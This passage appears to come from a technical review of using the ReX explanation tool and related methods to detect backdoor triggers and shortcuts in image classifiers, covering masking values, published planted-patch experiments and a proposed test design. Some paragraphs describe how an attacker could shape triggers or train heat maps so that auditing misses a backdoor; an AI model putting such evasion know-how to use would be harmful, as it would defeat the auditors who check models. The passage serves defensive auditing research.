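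These experiments used ordinary classifiers, so what follows about triggers is inferred from how the algorithm works.

A compact trigger that overrides everything else in the image should be easy for ReX to find. Any rectangle that contains the whole trigger keeps the label, so the search can narrow to a small area around it.

However, ReX's efficiency depends on the assumption that the pixels with the highest responsibility are in the regions with the highest responsibility. Chockler and colleagues, who present this as an observation, say that it can fail if the surrounding pixels have very low responsibility, "especially in the case of adversarial images", but that they don't encounter this in practice. The images they used weren't designed to defeat the search, whereas an attacker who knows that an auditor may use ReX has a reason to design one that is.

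The grass rule shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose the patch is surrounded by grass, and even a little visible grass stops the patch from working. Every large rectangle that contains the patch also contains grass, so the rectangle keeps the label only if it also contains enough of the horse. ReX will probably narrow its search to the horse and never search the area around the patch in detail. Yet the patch alone is a sufficient set, and an exact calculation would rank it first.

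A trigger can also be spread out. Suppose it consists of four small marks, one in each corner of the picture, and works only if all four are visible. If a vertical and a horizontal line cut the picture into four rectangles, each rectangle contains one mark, so trying different positions for the lines doesn't help. The rectangles all have a responsibility of 1/4, and ReX stops without refining any of them. The ranking stays very coarse, and the final set will probably be far larger than the trigger. The same problem could occur with a faint pattern that covers the whole picture.

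With the default settings, ReX can also rank a cue low when a picture contains two cues that each produce the label, as under the either-or rule. Several combinations may keep the label after the first cut, but ReX refines only the one with the smallest area. If that one contains the horse's head and not the watermark, ReX doesn't examine the watermark more closely from that starting cut. The watermark still receives some responsibility at the first level, but this is spread over a large rectangle, so its pixels rank low.

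ReX makes 20 starting cuts, so if one cut misses the second cue, another may find it. If the watermark is in the smallest combination for half the cuts on average, ReX is almost certain to refine it at least once. If this happens for only one cut in 20 on average, the chance that ReX never refines it is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The preference for small areas should usually help an auditor looking for a small patch near the edge of the picture, because a cut can easily separate such a patch from a large object. It helps less if the patch is near the centre and the object has a distinctive feature in a corner.

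This risk applies to cues that can replace each other. If the classifier needs both the patch and the head, any combination that keeps the label contains both, and ReX refines each in turn.

An auditor can reduce the risk by changing the settings, though this takes more queries. ReX can keep several combinations for refinement, or all of them, and can order them to favor regions that occur in the most combinations that kept the label. More starting cuts generally lead to smaller sets, but they can also make the weaker cue fainter, as happened with the photograph of the bus. For finding a second cue, keeping more combinations is probably better than adding starting cuts. The tool can also search the finished ranking for several separate sufficient sets, although a cue that ReX never refined will be harder to find.

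## What takes the place of the hidden pixels

A classifier accepts only complete pictures, so ReX must replace the pixels it hides with some masking value. A set of pixels that produces the label "horse" on a grey background may not produce it on a white one. Any claim that a set is sufficient or necessary therefore holds only for the masking value used.

Chockler and colleagues use a single masking value for the whole picture. Kelly and Chockler replace it with a masking function g: P → D, where P is the set of pixels and D is the range of values a pixel can take. A hidden pixel p gets the value g(p), which can differ from pixel to pixel. If g takes its values from a second photograph, for example, the revealed pixels appear on top of that photograph. By default, ReX uses g(p) = 0 for every pixel.

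Kelly and colleagues point out that ReX inserts the zeros after preprocessing, which converts colours into the numbers the network works with. Zero therefore doesn't necessarily mean black. For many ImageNet classifiers, preprocessing subtracts the average colour of the training pictures, so zero stands for that average. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the ImageNet average as a uniform grey. An auditor who can only upload ordinary image files has to pick a colour without knowing which one becomes zero.

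| Masking value | What the classifier sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Black, white, grey or the average colour | Cannot hide a patch of the same colour |
| Blur | A smeared version of the hidden pixels | Leaves large shapes and colours in place |
| Noise | Random values | Adds a texture that may affect the label |
| Inpainting | Content that another program generates to match the surroundings | Can put a shortcut back |
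| Another image | Part of a different photograph | Brings in objects of its own |

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them to illustrate the drawback of inpainting. Whether we hide the snow or the dog, the inpainting program fills the gap with snow, so the test can't reveal that the classifier depends on snow. Inpainting should work better for a copyright tag in a grassy corner, because the program would probably paint grass over it.

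### A black square on a stop sign

Suppose an attacker has planted a rule that makes a classifier answer "speed limit" whenever a small square in the corner of the picture is completely black. The auditor has a picture of a stop sign with this square. The classifier would otherwise label the sign correctly, and it labels an all-white picture "yield". We treat the square as one region and compare two masking values:

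| Picture sent to the classifier | Black masking value | White masking value |
|---|---|---|
| Everything hidden | speed limit | yield |
| Only the square visible | speed limit | speed limit |
| Only the square hidden | speed limit | stop |

When white replaces the hidden pixels, the tests correctly show that the black square is sufficient and necessary. When black replaces them, hiding the square doesn't change the picture. A picture with every pixel hidden is then all black, so it still contains the trigger, and the empty set of pixels is sufficient.

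No necessary set exists when hidden pixels are replaced with black, because every masked picture still has a black corner. Kelly and Chockler state that necessary sets always exist, since in the worst case the set is the whole picture, but this holds only if the fully masked picture gets a different label.

An attacker who knows ReX's default could make the trigger the colour that becomes zero, so masking the trigger would leave it unchanged. Masking with white would likewise fail to remove the white square that Wang and colleagues planted. But masking the corner of a clean picture with white would add that trigger and change the label to the attacker's target. An auditor could therefore find a solid-coloured trigger by chance, using a picture that never contained it.

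A blank picture can also get the target label without containing a trigger, like the blank scan labelled "no tumour". For example, if a traffic-sign classifier labels a plain grey picture "speed limit" with 5% confidence, and grey is the masking value, then the empty set of pixels is sufficient for the label of every "speed limit" picture.

The auditor can check for this by submitting the fully masked picture as a single query. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) sets a similar condition for a gradient-based method in medical imaging, that the blank image should score close to neutral for the class in question. A confidence threshold can also help. If the classifier is 99% confident about the triggered picture and the auditor requires half of that, the grey picture's 5% is too low. The threshold wouldn't help with the black square, because the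 black picture contains the trigger and may also get a high confidence score.

It's unclear how often blank pictures get confident labels. Picard and colleagues found that their networks confidently predicted a class for pictures containing only the masking value, for most of the values they tried. In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) report that solid-coloured pictures produced nearly equal probabilities for all classes. The two papers used different masking values and mostly different networks, so both may be right.

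### How much the masking value matters

Picard and colleagues prove that the masking value affects which explanation method is best, even for a linear model with score Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, where xᵢ is the value of pixel i and wᵢ is its weight. Setting the pixel to zero changes the score by wᵢxᵢ. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixel changes the score by wᵢ/2 on average.

For example, take a dark pixel with value x = 0.1 and weight w = 5, and a bright one with x = 0.9 and w = 1. Setting each to zero changes the score by 0.5 and 0.9 respectively, so the bright pixel seems more important. Noise that shifts each pixel by 0.5 changes the score by 2.5 and 0.5, so the dark pixel seems more important. So zeros can make a dark patch look unimportant even if the model gives it a large weight.

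Chanchal and colleagues measured the effect on ReX's sufficient sets. They used three convolutional networks and 150 pictures from each of three datasets, and compared four masking values, which they call minimum, maximum, average and zero. These are the average sizes on ImageNet, as a share of the picture:

| Network | Minimum | Maximum | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.8% | 7.0% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
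| EfficientNet-V2 | 9.7% | 10.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| RegNetY-12GF | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.2% | 1.8% |

For ResNet-50, the choice of masking value more than doubled the size of the set. For EfficientNet-V2, the sets were similar in size but often contained different pixels. Chanchal and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two set sizes. The average score between pairs of masking values was 0.50 to 0.65 on ImageNet, depending on the network, and 0.31 to 0.39 on PASCAL VOC. For two sets of equal size, a score of 0.31 means that 31% of the pixels in each set are also in the other.

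When the overlap is low, an auditor who used another masking value might have found a different region. Both sets may still be correct, because a picture can have several sufficient sets. No masking value was consistently best for a given network or dataset.

Gradient-based methods also depend on this choice. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three starting images for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a starting image to the real one. On 500 ImageNet pictures, the method's quality score was 0.156 with an all-zero image, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. Scores for the paper's own variant ranged only from 0.314 to 0.345. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tests twelve starting images. The constant ones gave results within 8.4% of each other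 on two measures of how well the method locates the object, while the effect of the others depended on the network.

### Pictures unlike any in the training data

A more general objection applies to every masking value in the table. A classifier's training photographs probably don't include a horse's ear on a plain grey field. Such a picture is out of distribution, meaning it differs from the kind of data the classifier was trained on. Picard and colleagues cite an argument by Sara Hooker and others that, when a classifier does worse on such pictures, we can't tell whether the cause is the missing information or the unfamiliar kind of picture.

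Picard and colleagues found support for this concern when they masked pictures with 11 different values. They measured how unusual each masked picture was by comparing the network's internal representation of it with that of the most similar training picture. Masking values that were better at removing information produced more unusual pictures.

They also found that about 80% of the area under the insertion curve came from out-of-distribution pictures, while the area under the deletion curve, made by hiding pixels in a complete picture, came mostly from pictures closer to the training distribution. For a small patch, the objection should therefore apply less to a necessity test than to a sufficiency test, because the necessity test leaves most of the photograph intact.

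A classifier can also respond to partly revealed pictures in ways it doesn't respond to the complete ones. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) tested 72 classifiers on pairs of pictures with the same object on different backgrounds, gradually revealing both pictures and comparing their scores at each stage. Revealing the pictures patch by patch, instead of fading them in from a blur, increased the total difference in scores by about 80%. The part of this total that agreed with the difference between the complete pictures hardly changed, but the part from pairs whose complete pictures scored almost the same more than quadrupled. These differences in scores don't always change the top-1 label.

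Kelly and colleagues accept that almost every image ReX creates with its default setting is out of distribution, but they argue that classifiers still give these images "sane" labels and that the sufficient sets almost always overlap the object as a person would outline it. If the labels were arbitrary, we wouldn't expect the sets to overlap the object so often.

This is reasonable evidence for classifiers that rely on the object, but it is less reassuring in a search for shortcuts. A shortcut would produce a set of pixels outside the object, but so could the masking. Chanchal and colleagues show a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, for which all four masking values led to sets that EfficientNet-V2 labelled "ibex" although they contained no part of the animal. They chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

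### Switching off parts of the network

Chanchal and colleagues propose to avoid masking values altogether. Their method, Activation-Deactivation, leaves the picture as it is and switches off the parts of the network that process the hidden pixels. They built a version called ConvAD for convolutional networks, in which each layer computes its outputs from small windows of the previous layer:

1. Give the network the original picture and a separate mask that marks each pixel as visible or hidden.
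2. After a convolution, calculate what fraction of each output's window was visible.
3. Set the output to zero if this fraction is no higher than a threshold τ, and keep it otherwise.
4. Update the mask to show which outputs remain, and repeat for the next layer.

If three of the nine inputs in a 3 by 3 window are visible, the fraction is 1/3. The network keeps that output if τ is 0 and switches it off if τ is 0.5. When nothing is hidden, every fraction is 1, so the modified network gives the same answers as the original. Chanchal and colleagues prove this equivalence and say that LayerMask, an earlier method with a similar aim, doesn't guarantee it.

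ConvAD can't separate visible from hidden pixels perfectly. A window at the edge of the mask contains both, so keeping its output lets some hidden information through, while switching it off loses some visible information. Chanchal and colleagues call this leakage. Leakage is worse when the hidden pixels are scattered, because many windows then contain both visible and hidden pixels.

The paper tests the method by pasting each sufficient set onto 100 solid-coloured pictures and 100 photographs of other classes, then counting how often the network still gives the original label. It uses τ = 0 throughout. ConvAD's sets kept the label more often than sets from the four masking values in most comparisons, and the paper reports an average improvement of 30% to 40% over other methods. ConvAD's sets also transferred up to 22% better to other networks. Sets kept the label much less often on photographs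 than on plain colours, and even those with at least 90% of the original confidence kept it on only about 20% of photographs.

The size of ConvAD's sets may explain part of its advantage, since a larger piece of an object should be easier to recognise on a new background. On ImageNet, the sets averaged 7.1% of the picture for ResNet-50, 16.3% for EfficientNet-V2 and 7.7% for RegNetY-12GF. The improvement was largest for EfficientNet-V2 and RegNetY-12GF, the two networks for which ConvAD's sets were much larger than those from any masking value. Chanchal and colleagues discount one LayerMask variant's good transfer results because its sets were so large.

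The zeros inside the network are also replacement values, and the later layers may rarely have received large blocks of them during training. The experiments test this only indirectly, through the quality of the resulting sets.

ConvAD changes how the network runs, so it requires white-box access. An auditor with only black-box access would have to ask the model's owner to run it. ConvAD also doesn't yet work for vision transformers. Picard and colleagues' proposed solution requires white-box access too, because it makes a masking image for each network by adjusting an image until the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are close to zero.

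### Requiring several masking values to agree

An auditor with only black-box access can repeat the sufficiency test with several masking functions and accept a set of pixels only if it keeps the label under all of them. This is multi-context sufficiency, where the contexts are the fully masked pictures, one for each masking function. In the stop sign example, the empty set passes with black but fails with white, so the minimal set that passes both is the black square. A group of pixels that happens to resemble an ibex against grey is less likely to resemble one against white, noise and a photograph of a street as well.

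This stricter test usually gives larger sets, since a set that is sufficient for every masking value has to contain a minimal sufficient set for each one. If the classifier isn't monotonic, the union of the sets that ReX finds for each value may not be sufficient.

Checking one suspected patch with five masking values takes five queries instead of one. A complete search of a 224 by 224 picture takes a little over 2,100 queries, so five searches would take about 10,600. The total falls to about 2,800 if the auditor ranks the pixels with one masking value and uses all five only for the extraction, which takes far fewer queries than the ranking. It would be somewhat higher if the set has to grow before it passes every test. But a ranking made by masking with black could still miss a black trigger.

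Kelly and Chockler see no natural way to extend necessary sets to multiple contexts. An auditor can still hide a suspected patch with several masking values, one at a time, and record the label for each. If only white changes the label, the white pixels may be responsible. If black, grey, noise and inpainting all change "speed limit" back to "stop", removing the patch is a much better explanation.

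## Experiments with planted patches

If an experimenter plants a patch that determines a classifier's label, we know in advance that a good explanation should include the patch. We can't check explanations for ordinary photographs this way, because nobody can say which pixels a network should need to recognise a ladybird.

There appears to be no published experiment that runs ReX on a classifier with a planted backdoor or a deliberately trained shortcut. The nearest evidence comes from two earlier tools by some of the same researchers, from patches that they pasted into pictures for ordinary classifiers, and from experiments on other explanation methods. Such experiments can ask three things about a method:

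1. Does it mark the patch in a picture where the patch decides the label?
2. Does its output alert somebody who doesn't know about the patch?
3. Does it stay quiet when the classifier doesn't depend on the patch?

Most published results address only the first question. An auditor needs answers to the other two just as much, because a method that marked every conspicuous patch would do very well on the first but be useless in practice.

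### A trigger on a face recogniser

Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, tested a black-box tool called DeepCover on a backdoored version of VGG Face, a face recognition network. The trigger was a square in the lower right corner of the picture. DeepCover and ReX both look for sufficient sets by revealing pixels in ranked order, and differ only in how they rank the pixels.

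DeepCover's ranking comes from software testing, where a line of code is suspicious if it runs often in failed tests and rarely in successful ones. The tool masks random pixels 2,000 times, which is about as many queries as ReX probably needs, and records whether each masked picture keeps the label. If it does, DeepCover masks more pixels the next time, and if not, fewer, so that it collects a balanced mix of both outcomes. It then scores each pixel with a formula such as Ochiai's:

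score = a_ef / √((a_ef + a_nf)(a_ef + a_ep))

In software testing, a_ef is the number of failed tests that ran a given line of code, a_nf is the number of failed tests that didn't, and a_ep is the number of successful tests that ran it. For images, the paper replaces "ran the line" with "the pixel was visible" and "failed" with "the label changed".

Taken literally, this would rank a trigger last. Suppose 1,000 masked pictures keep the attacker's label and 1,000 lose it, and a trigger pixel is visible in all of the first group and none of the second. Then a_ef and the score are both 0. A pixel that has no influence and is visible in half of each group scores 500/1,000 = 0.5. If we instead count the pictures in which a pixel is hidden, the trigger pixel scores 1 and the other still scores 0.5. The software presumably counts this way, since it could hardly have found the trigger otherwise.

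Sun and colleagues measured success by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that two regions share divided by the number in either one. The 8% of pixels that DeepCover ranked highest had an average IoU of 0.6 with the trigger, and the IoU was at least 0.5 for 80% of the triggers. If the trigger also covered 8% of the picture, an IoU of 0.6 would mean that three quarters of the top-ranked pixels lay inside it, while the same number of pixels chosen at random would have an IoU of about 0.04.

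So DeepCover clearly marked the trigger. But it may not have alerted an auditor, because someone who doesn't know the trigger's size has no reason to look at the top 8%. Sun and colleagues don't report a matching test on a version of VGG Face without the backdoor, so we don't know how often the same procedure would highlight the corner of an ordinary portrait.

The extraction step doesn't need a cutoff, since it stops when the label returns. According to Sun and colleagues, DeepCover traced the attacker's label to "a small part of its embedded trigger". If one part of a trigger is enough to produce the label, another part may be too, so hiding only the pixels in the sufficient set may leave the label unchanged. An auditor should hide the whole visible pattern before concluding that the label doesn't depend on it.

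It also makes IoU a poor score for minimal sets. A set containing a quarter of the trigger and nothing else would have an IoU of 0.25 and count as a failure, even if that quarter was enough to produce the network's output.

DeepCover also found a possible shortcut that nobody had planted. Xception, a network for ImageNet pictures, correctly labelled a photograph "cowboy hat", but DeepCover's explanation highlighted the face and not the hat. Sun and colleagues conclude that the network did not base its decision on the hat. The masking test supports only the weaker claim that the face was enough without the hat, since the hat might also have been enough without the face. The result would still be useful to an auditor, because nobody had told the researchers to look at faces.

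### A red panda pasted into other pictures

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues pasted part of a red panda at random positions into 1,000 pictures. They used only pictures that two ordinary networks, VGG16 and MobileNet, then labelled "red panda". The pasted part works much like a trigger, although it is a good reason for the label. The table shows how often each tool's highest-ranked pixels overlapped with the panda by at least a given IoU. Extremal, one of the tools, searches for the most effective mask of a fixed area.

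| Minimum IoU | DeepCover | Extremal | RISE | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76.7% | 70.7% | 55.8% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 54.9% | 21.5% | 42.9% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 25.7% | 0% |

For two regions of equal size, an IoU of 0.5 means that they share two thirds of their pixels, and an IoU of 0.7 means that they share 82%. DeepCover found the panda most often, but when RISE found the panda, it outlined it most precisely. Grad-CAM's result of zero is odd because it did well in the comparison with ReX on ResNet50, and may have more to do with the set-up than with the method.

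*Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) tested CET, an early version of ReX that ranks pixels by responsibility in much the same way, on the same benchmark. CET found the panda, with an IoU of at least 0.5, in 72.3% of cases. This is the most direct published evidence that ranking pixels by responsibility can locate a planted region that decides the label.

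The result may not transfer exactly to ReX. CET used more starting cuts (50, compared with ReX's default of 20), but it stopped refining once a rectangle's height or width was less than a tenth of the picture's, or about 22 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture. ReX keeps cutting until a rectangle has fewer than ten pixels in total, so it should be able to fit a small patch more closely.

For the benchmark, Sun and colleagues also assume that if a network labels the picture "red panda", the explanation must lie within the pasted pixels. This is plausible for a panda pasted onto an unrelated photograph, but some of the original background might contribute. Masking the panda would test whether it is necessary for the label, and masking everything else would test whether it is sufficient.

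### Patches that should be ignored

In the Photobombing test, by contrast, the patch doesn't matter, and a good explanation avoids it. Chockler, Kroening and Sun introduced the test and CET together to address problems such as dirt on a camera lens or a person walking into the scene. They covered parts of the objects in ImageNet photographs and recorded which pixels they had covered. More than 60% of CET's explanations did not overlap with the occlusion at all, which the paper describes as almost 20% better than RISE, the next best tool. The conference version, *Explanations for Occluded Images* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021), treats zero overlap as the mark of a good explanation.

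Chockler and colleagues later used such a collection to compare ReX with other tools on three networks, with occlusions placed where they did not change the label. They measured the average share of each explanation that lay outside the occlusion:

| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| KernelShap | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| LIME | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| RISE | 88% | 89% | 90% |
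| Grad-CAM | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| GradientShap | 85% | 88% | 85% |

These percentages need a baseline, such as an explanation spread evenly over the whole picture. If an occlusion covers a fraction f of the picture, a fraction f of that explanation falls on the occlusion, so the explanation scores 1 − f without identifying anything.

KernelShap's results give a rough estimate of f. Its explanations covered 66% of the picture for ResNet50, 52% for ViT and 38% for ConvNext, yet it scored 92% on all three. Grad-CAM's explanations for ViT covered 60% and also scored 92%. So the occlusions probably covered about 8% of the picture on average, and a tool could score about 92% without any information about where they were.

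On ResNet50, only 2.6% of ReX's average explanation fell on the occlusion, about a third of what an even spread would produce. On the vision transformer, ViT, it was 4.5%. LIME and Grad-CAM did worse than an even spread on ResNet50, with 11% and 15%. Their results could simply reflect where the occlusions were, because in the 2021 experiment they covered part of the object, and a coarse heat map centred on the object would tend to include them.

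ReX's explanations were also smaller. On ResNet50 they covered 3.0% of the picture, compared with 5.1% for LIME and 4.6% for Grad-CAM. By multiplying the averages, we estimate that in a 224 by 224 picture ReX included about 40 pixels of the occlusion, LIME about 270 and Grad-CAM about 340. These figures are approximate because the product of two averages can differ from the average of the products.

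The colour of the occlusions could matter too. Chockler and colleagues describe them as black in one part of the paper and as random colour patches in another. If an occlusion had the same colour as ReX's masking value, revealing it would change nothing, so avoiding it would not be evidence that ReX works well. This probably didn't happen, since ReX's default masking value isn't necessarily black.

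The Photobombing test is relevant to the third question. The networks had no known dependence on the occlusions, and ReX largely ignored them even though they were conspicuous. The test provides no evidence on the first question, because a tool with a rule against returning foreign patches would score 100% and still miss every trigger.

The test could penalise a correct answer. The experimenters counted an occlusion as irrelevant because adding it left the label unchanged. A copyright tag added to a photograph of a horse would also count as irrelevant, since the label is "horse" before and after. But under the either-or rule, the tag alone is enough for the label, so a tool that returned it would be right. A plain black patch is unlikely to produce the label on its own, but for a watermark the experimenters would also have to check that it does not.

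### Heat maps scored against backdoors

Other researchers have used backdoors to check heat maps against the known location of the trigger. In *What Do You See?* (2020), Lin, Lee and Celik compared seven explanation methods on 36 backdoored ImageNet models. Half the models had a single target label and the other half had several. In the single-target models, the trigger was a grey square of 20 by 20, 40 by 40 or 60 by 60 pixels, either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The three sizes, two types of placement and three network designs give 18 models. In a 224 by 224 picture, the smallest square covers 0.8% of the area and the largest 7.2%. The backdoors did not lower the models' accuracy on ordinary pictures by much.

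The researchers scored each method on two measures, one of which was IoU with the trigger. For VGG-16 with the largest square, the seven methods scored between 0.22 and 0.64 across both measures, so some missed much of a large planted trigger. For a multi-target VGG-16 model with triggers of different shapes, scores ranged from 0.18 to 1.00.

These low scores don't carry over directly to tested sets of pixels. If only the trigger in a picture can produce the attacker's label, then every set of pixels that keeps the label must contain enough of the trigger to work, however badly a heat map ranked the pixels. A bad ranking makes the set larger, and if the heat map ranked the trigger last, the set would grow to almost the whole picture before the label returned.

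ReX's sufficient sets must therefore include at least part of such a trigger, provided that the masked background does not produce the attacker's label by itself. An experiment would mainly need to measure how many other pixels the sets include, because a set containing the trigger and half of the picture would be correct but would not help anyone find the trigger.

A heat map can also make the opposite error and mark an inactive trigger. In an example from *Xplain* (Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2024), a trigger in the top right corner changes a picture's label from "tree" to "forest", but the same trigger in the bottom right corner has no effect. *Xplain* reports that Integrated Gradients and three of its variants still mark the moved trigger as important.

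Integrated Gradients compares the picture x with a starting picture x′, often a black one. It gives pixel i the value

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0, the starting picture, to 1, the real one. If a pixel is black in both pictures, the first factor is 0, so the pixel gets no importance even if it belongs to a black trigger. This is the gradient version of the problem with masking a black square in black.

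Kumari and colleagues' method, Xplain, adds noise to the pictures along the path and includes a second starting picture at every step. They report that it correctly identifies when a moved trigger has no effect. Like competing methods, it needs gradients, so an auditor with only black-box access can't use it.

Masking tests are a simple remedy for this error. If the auditor hides the moved trigger, the label stays "tree", and if the auditor reveals only the trigger, the label is presumably something else. These two queries are enough to show that the patch has no effect in either test. However, the auditor would then miss a backdoor that works when the trigger is in another corner. ReX would also miss it, because it hides and reveals pixels without moving them.

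The example also shows how a trigger can depend on the rest of the picture. Kumari and colleagues attribute the label change to a link between the trigger and the tree's pixels. If the trigger works only with the tree, a sufficient set for "forest" must include parts of both, as under the both-needed rule. The set would then look more like an ordinary explanation with a few stray pixels than a planted patch.

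### Classifiers trained on artificial shortcuts

Putting a shortcut into the training data does not guarantee that a classifier will use it. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, check this before they test anything else. Their pictures show items of clothing on unrelated photographic backgrounds, in ten classes, with one of three artificial shortcuts:

- a coloured square in the upper left corner
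- a type of background that tends to accompany the class
- a colour cast over the whole picture

The experiments used correlation strengths of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 between the shortcut and the label. With ten classes, 0.1 corresponds to chance. As the correlation increased, the networks became more accurate on test pictures with the same correlation and less accurate on pictures with random cues. The drop was largest for the square and the colour cast. This confirms that the networks had learned to use the shortcuts.

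Dembinsky and colleagues tested whether researchers can use outlines of the object to train a network to stop relying on a shortcut. They did not test whether explanations can detect one. Training methods that push the network's heat map towards the object shifted up to 14 percentage points more of the importance onto it on average, but improved average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Methods that change the training pictures, for example by showing the object without its background, improved average accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

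So a heat map can move onto the object while the classifier's behaviour hardly changes. This makes the third question harder to answer with heat maps, because a heat map that doesn't highlight a patch is weak evidence that the classifier ignores it. Anyone who trains a network to produce heat maps that highlight the object could hide a shortcut from an auditor without removing it.

Tested sets are less vulnerable to this, because training can change which sets are sufficient only by changing at least some of the labels that the classifier gives to masked pictures. But finding a sufficient set on the object doesn't rule out a shortcut or backdoor, because the square in the corner might be sufficient too.

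Dembinsky and colleagues also measured reliance on the shortcut more directly. They showed each network pictures with only the object and pictures with only the shortcut, and subtracted one accuracy from the other:

Φ = A_FG − A_SC

A_FG is the accuracy with only the object visible, and A_SC is the accuracy with only the shortcut visible. If a network labelled 60% of the object-only pictures correctly and gave 85% of the shortcut-only pictures the label associated with the shortcut, Φ would be 60 − 85 = −25 percentage points. Measuring Φ essentially repeats the sufficiency test for a known region over a whole collection of pictures. Unlike a search with ReX, it requires knowing the shortcut in advance.

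ReX would probably handle the colour cast badly. Every pixel of the object carries the cast, so no choice of visible pixels can separate the cast from the object. If a network recognised a shirt by a red tint, the sufficient set might be a piece of red-tinted shirt, and an auditor would see only a piece of shirt. Recolouring the picture, unlike masking it, would expose this shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues found a related limit when training with masked backgrounds. The method helped most against the square and strongly correlated backgrounds, and less consistently against the colour cast.

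### Alerting someone who does not know the patch

The second question is the hardest to test, because the experimenters always know what they planted. SpRAy, the method that revealed the blue border on aeroplane pictures by automatically grouping heat maps, is one attempt to work without that knowledge.

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy in a comparison of methods that correct shortcuts. Many of these methods require training images to be grouped by whether they contain the misleading feature. Delzer and Bender ran each such method twice, once with the true groups and once with the groups that SpRAy suggested. They deliberately made the conditions difficult by using little data and a very strong link between the misleading feature and the label. They conclude that SpRAy performs poorly when the features are complex or when one group is much smaller than the other.

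Small groups are less of a problem for a search with ReX, which can test a single watermarked picture without any unwatermarked ones. They would become a problem again if an auditor grouped thousands of sufficient sets to summarise them, because a trigger that appeared in two pictures out of ten thousand would form a very small group.

Weak shortcuts are another challenge, which most experiments with planted patches avoid by making the patch decisive. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, studied shortcuts of different strengths in text. They inserted actors' names into movie reviews so that one name went with positive reviews and another with negative ones. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained such names, inserting the misleading name into test reviews lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points. They also cite earlier work in which each explanation method's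 success varied with the type of shortcut and the method's settings, so an image experiment with only one kind of patch could be misleading.

### What a direct test of ReX would need

A direct test could use two classifiers trained on the same photographs, one with a backdoor and one without. The experimenters would run ReX on both, with and without the trigger in the picture:

| Classifier | Trigger in the picture | What ReX should return |
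|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | yes | part of the trigger |
| Backdoored | no | part of the object |
| Clean | yes | part of the object |
| Clean | no | part of the object |

The first row addresses the first question, and the third row addresses the third. To answer the second, the experimenters could show the resulting sets to people who don't know which classifier has the backdoor and count how often they pick the right one.

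These people would need a rule for raising an alarm. Flagging every set with pixels outside the object would cause constant false alarms on a clean classifier, because ReX's sets for ResNet50 on ordinary PASCAL photographs lay only 64% inside the object's outline on average. A better rule would flag a set only if it is small and compact, it produces the label by itself, and removing it restores a more plausible label.

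Even a good rule could produce mostly false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose ten of an auditor's 10,000 pictures contain a trigger, and the rule catches eight of them but also flags 1% of the other pictures. The auditor then has about 108 flagged pictures, of which eight contain a trigger. That is few enough to examine by hand, but the 80% detection rate is not very informative without the false alarm rate.

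The triggers should also vary in size, position and visibility, and should include some that ReX seems likely to handle badly, such as four separate marks in the corners of the image. A compact square that overrides every class is the easiest case, because any tested set has to contain part of it.

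## What the explanation of one image cannot show

A sufficient set is guaranteed to contain part of a trigger only if the trigger is in the image and nothing else in the image can produce the label. An auditor with a single image usually doesn't know whether either condition holds.

### The trigger may not be in the picture

Suppose an attacker adds a backdoor that makes a classifier give the target label whenever the trigger is present, but leaves its other answers unchanged. An ordinary photograph of a stop sign doesn't contain the trigger, and hiding pixels can't add it unless the masking value happens to form one, as with the black square. Except in that case, the clean and backdoored classifiers give the same label to every masked version of the photograph.

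The output variable O then follows the same equation in both causal models, so they have the same sufficient, necessary and complete sets, and every pixel has the same responsibility in both. ReX would also return the same set for both classifiers if it ran with the same random seed, because it uses only the labels they output.

This proof assumes an idealised backdoor. In practice, training on altered pictures changes the whole network slightly, so the explanations of clean pictures may change too. But explanations also differ between networks without backdoors. Kelly and colleagues studied 15 ordinary models and compared the sufficient sets for the best model of each of five designs on the same ImageNet pictures. The average Dice score between two models was only 0.14 to 0.30. The sets would probably overlap more for two networks of the same design, but an unusual set for a clean picture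 is still weak evidence of a backdoor.

Even a stricter kind of explanation gives no guarantee for any input other than the one explained, as *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) points out. The paper defines a part of an input as "deletion sufficient" if the classifier's answer stays the same whichever other parts we delete. For images, when deletion means masking, this is the condition for a multi-context sufficient set over all maskings.

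One of its examples is a classifier that recognises graphs without cycles, where a graph is a set of nodes joined by lines. Deleting parts of such a graph can't create a cycle, so a single node is a deletion sufficient explanation, although we learn almost nothing about the graph from it. A similar problem arises with a clean image, because deleting parts of it can't create a trigger.

Altering clean pictures can also fail to reveal a backdoor's target label. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) made small adversarial changes to clean pictures until backdoored models misclassified them, without aiming for any particular wrong label. The attacker's target was among the least common results, and in one model only about 1% of the pictures received it. The search used the models' gradients, so an auditor who can only mask pixels would have far less information.

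An auditor with white-box access can make better use of clean pictures. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, note that the neurons responsible for a backdoor may stay inactive on clean inputs. Their tool, SODA, therefore changes the value of a neuron directly, from x to x′ = ax + b, and measures the average effect on the score y_c of each class c:

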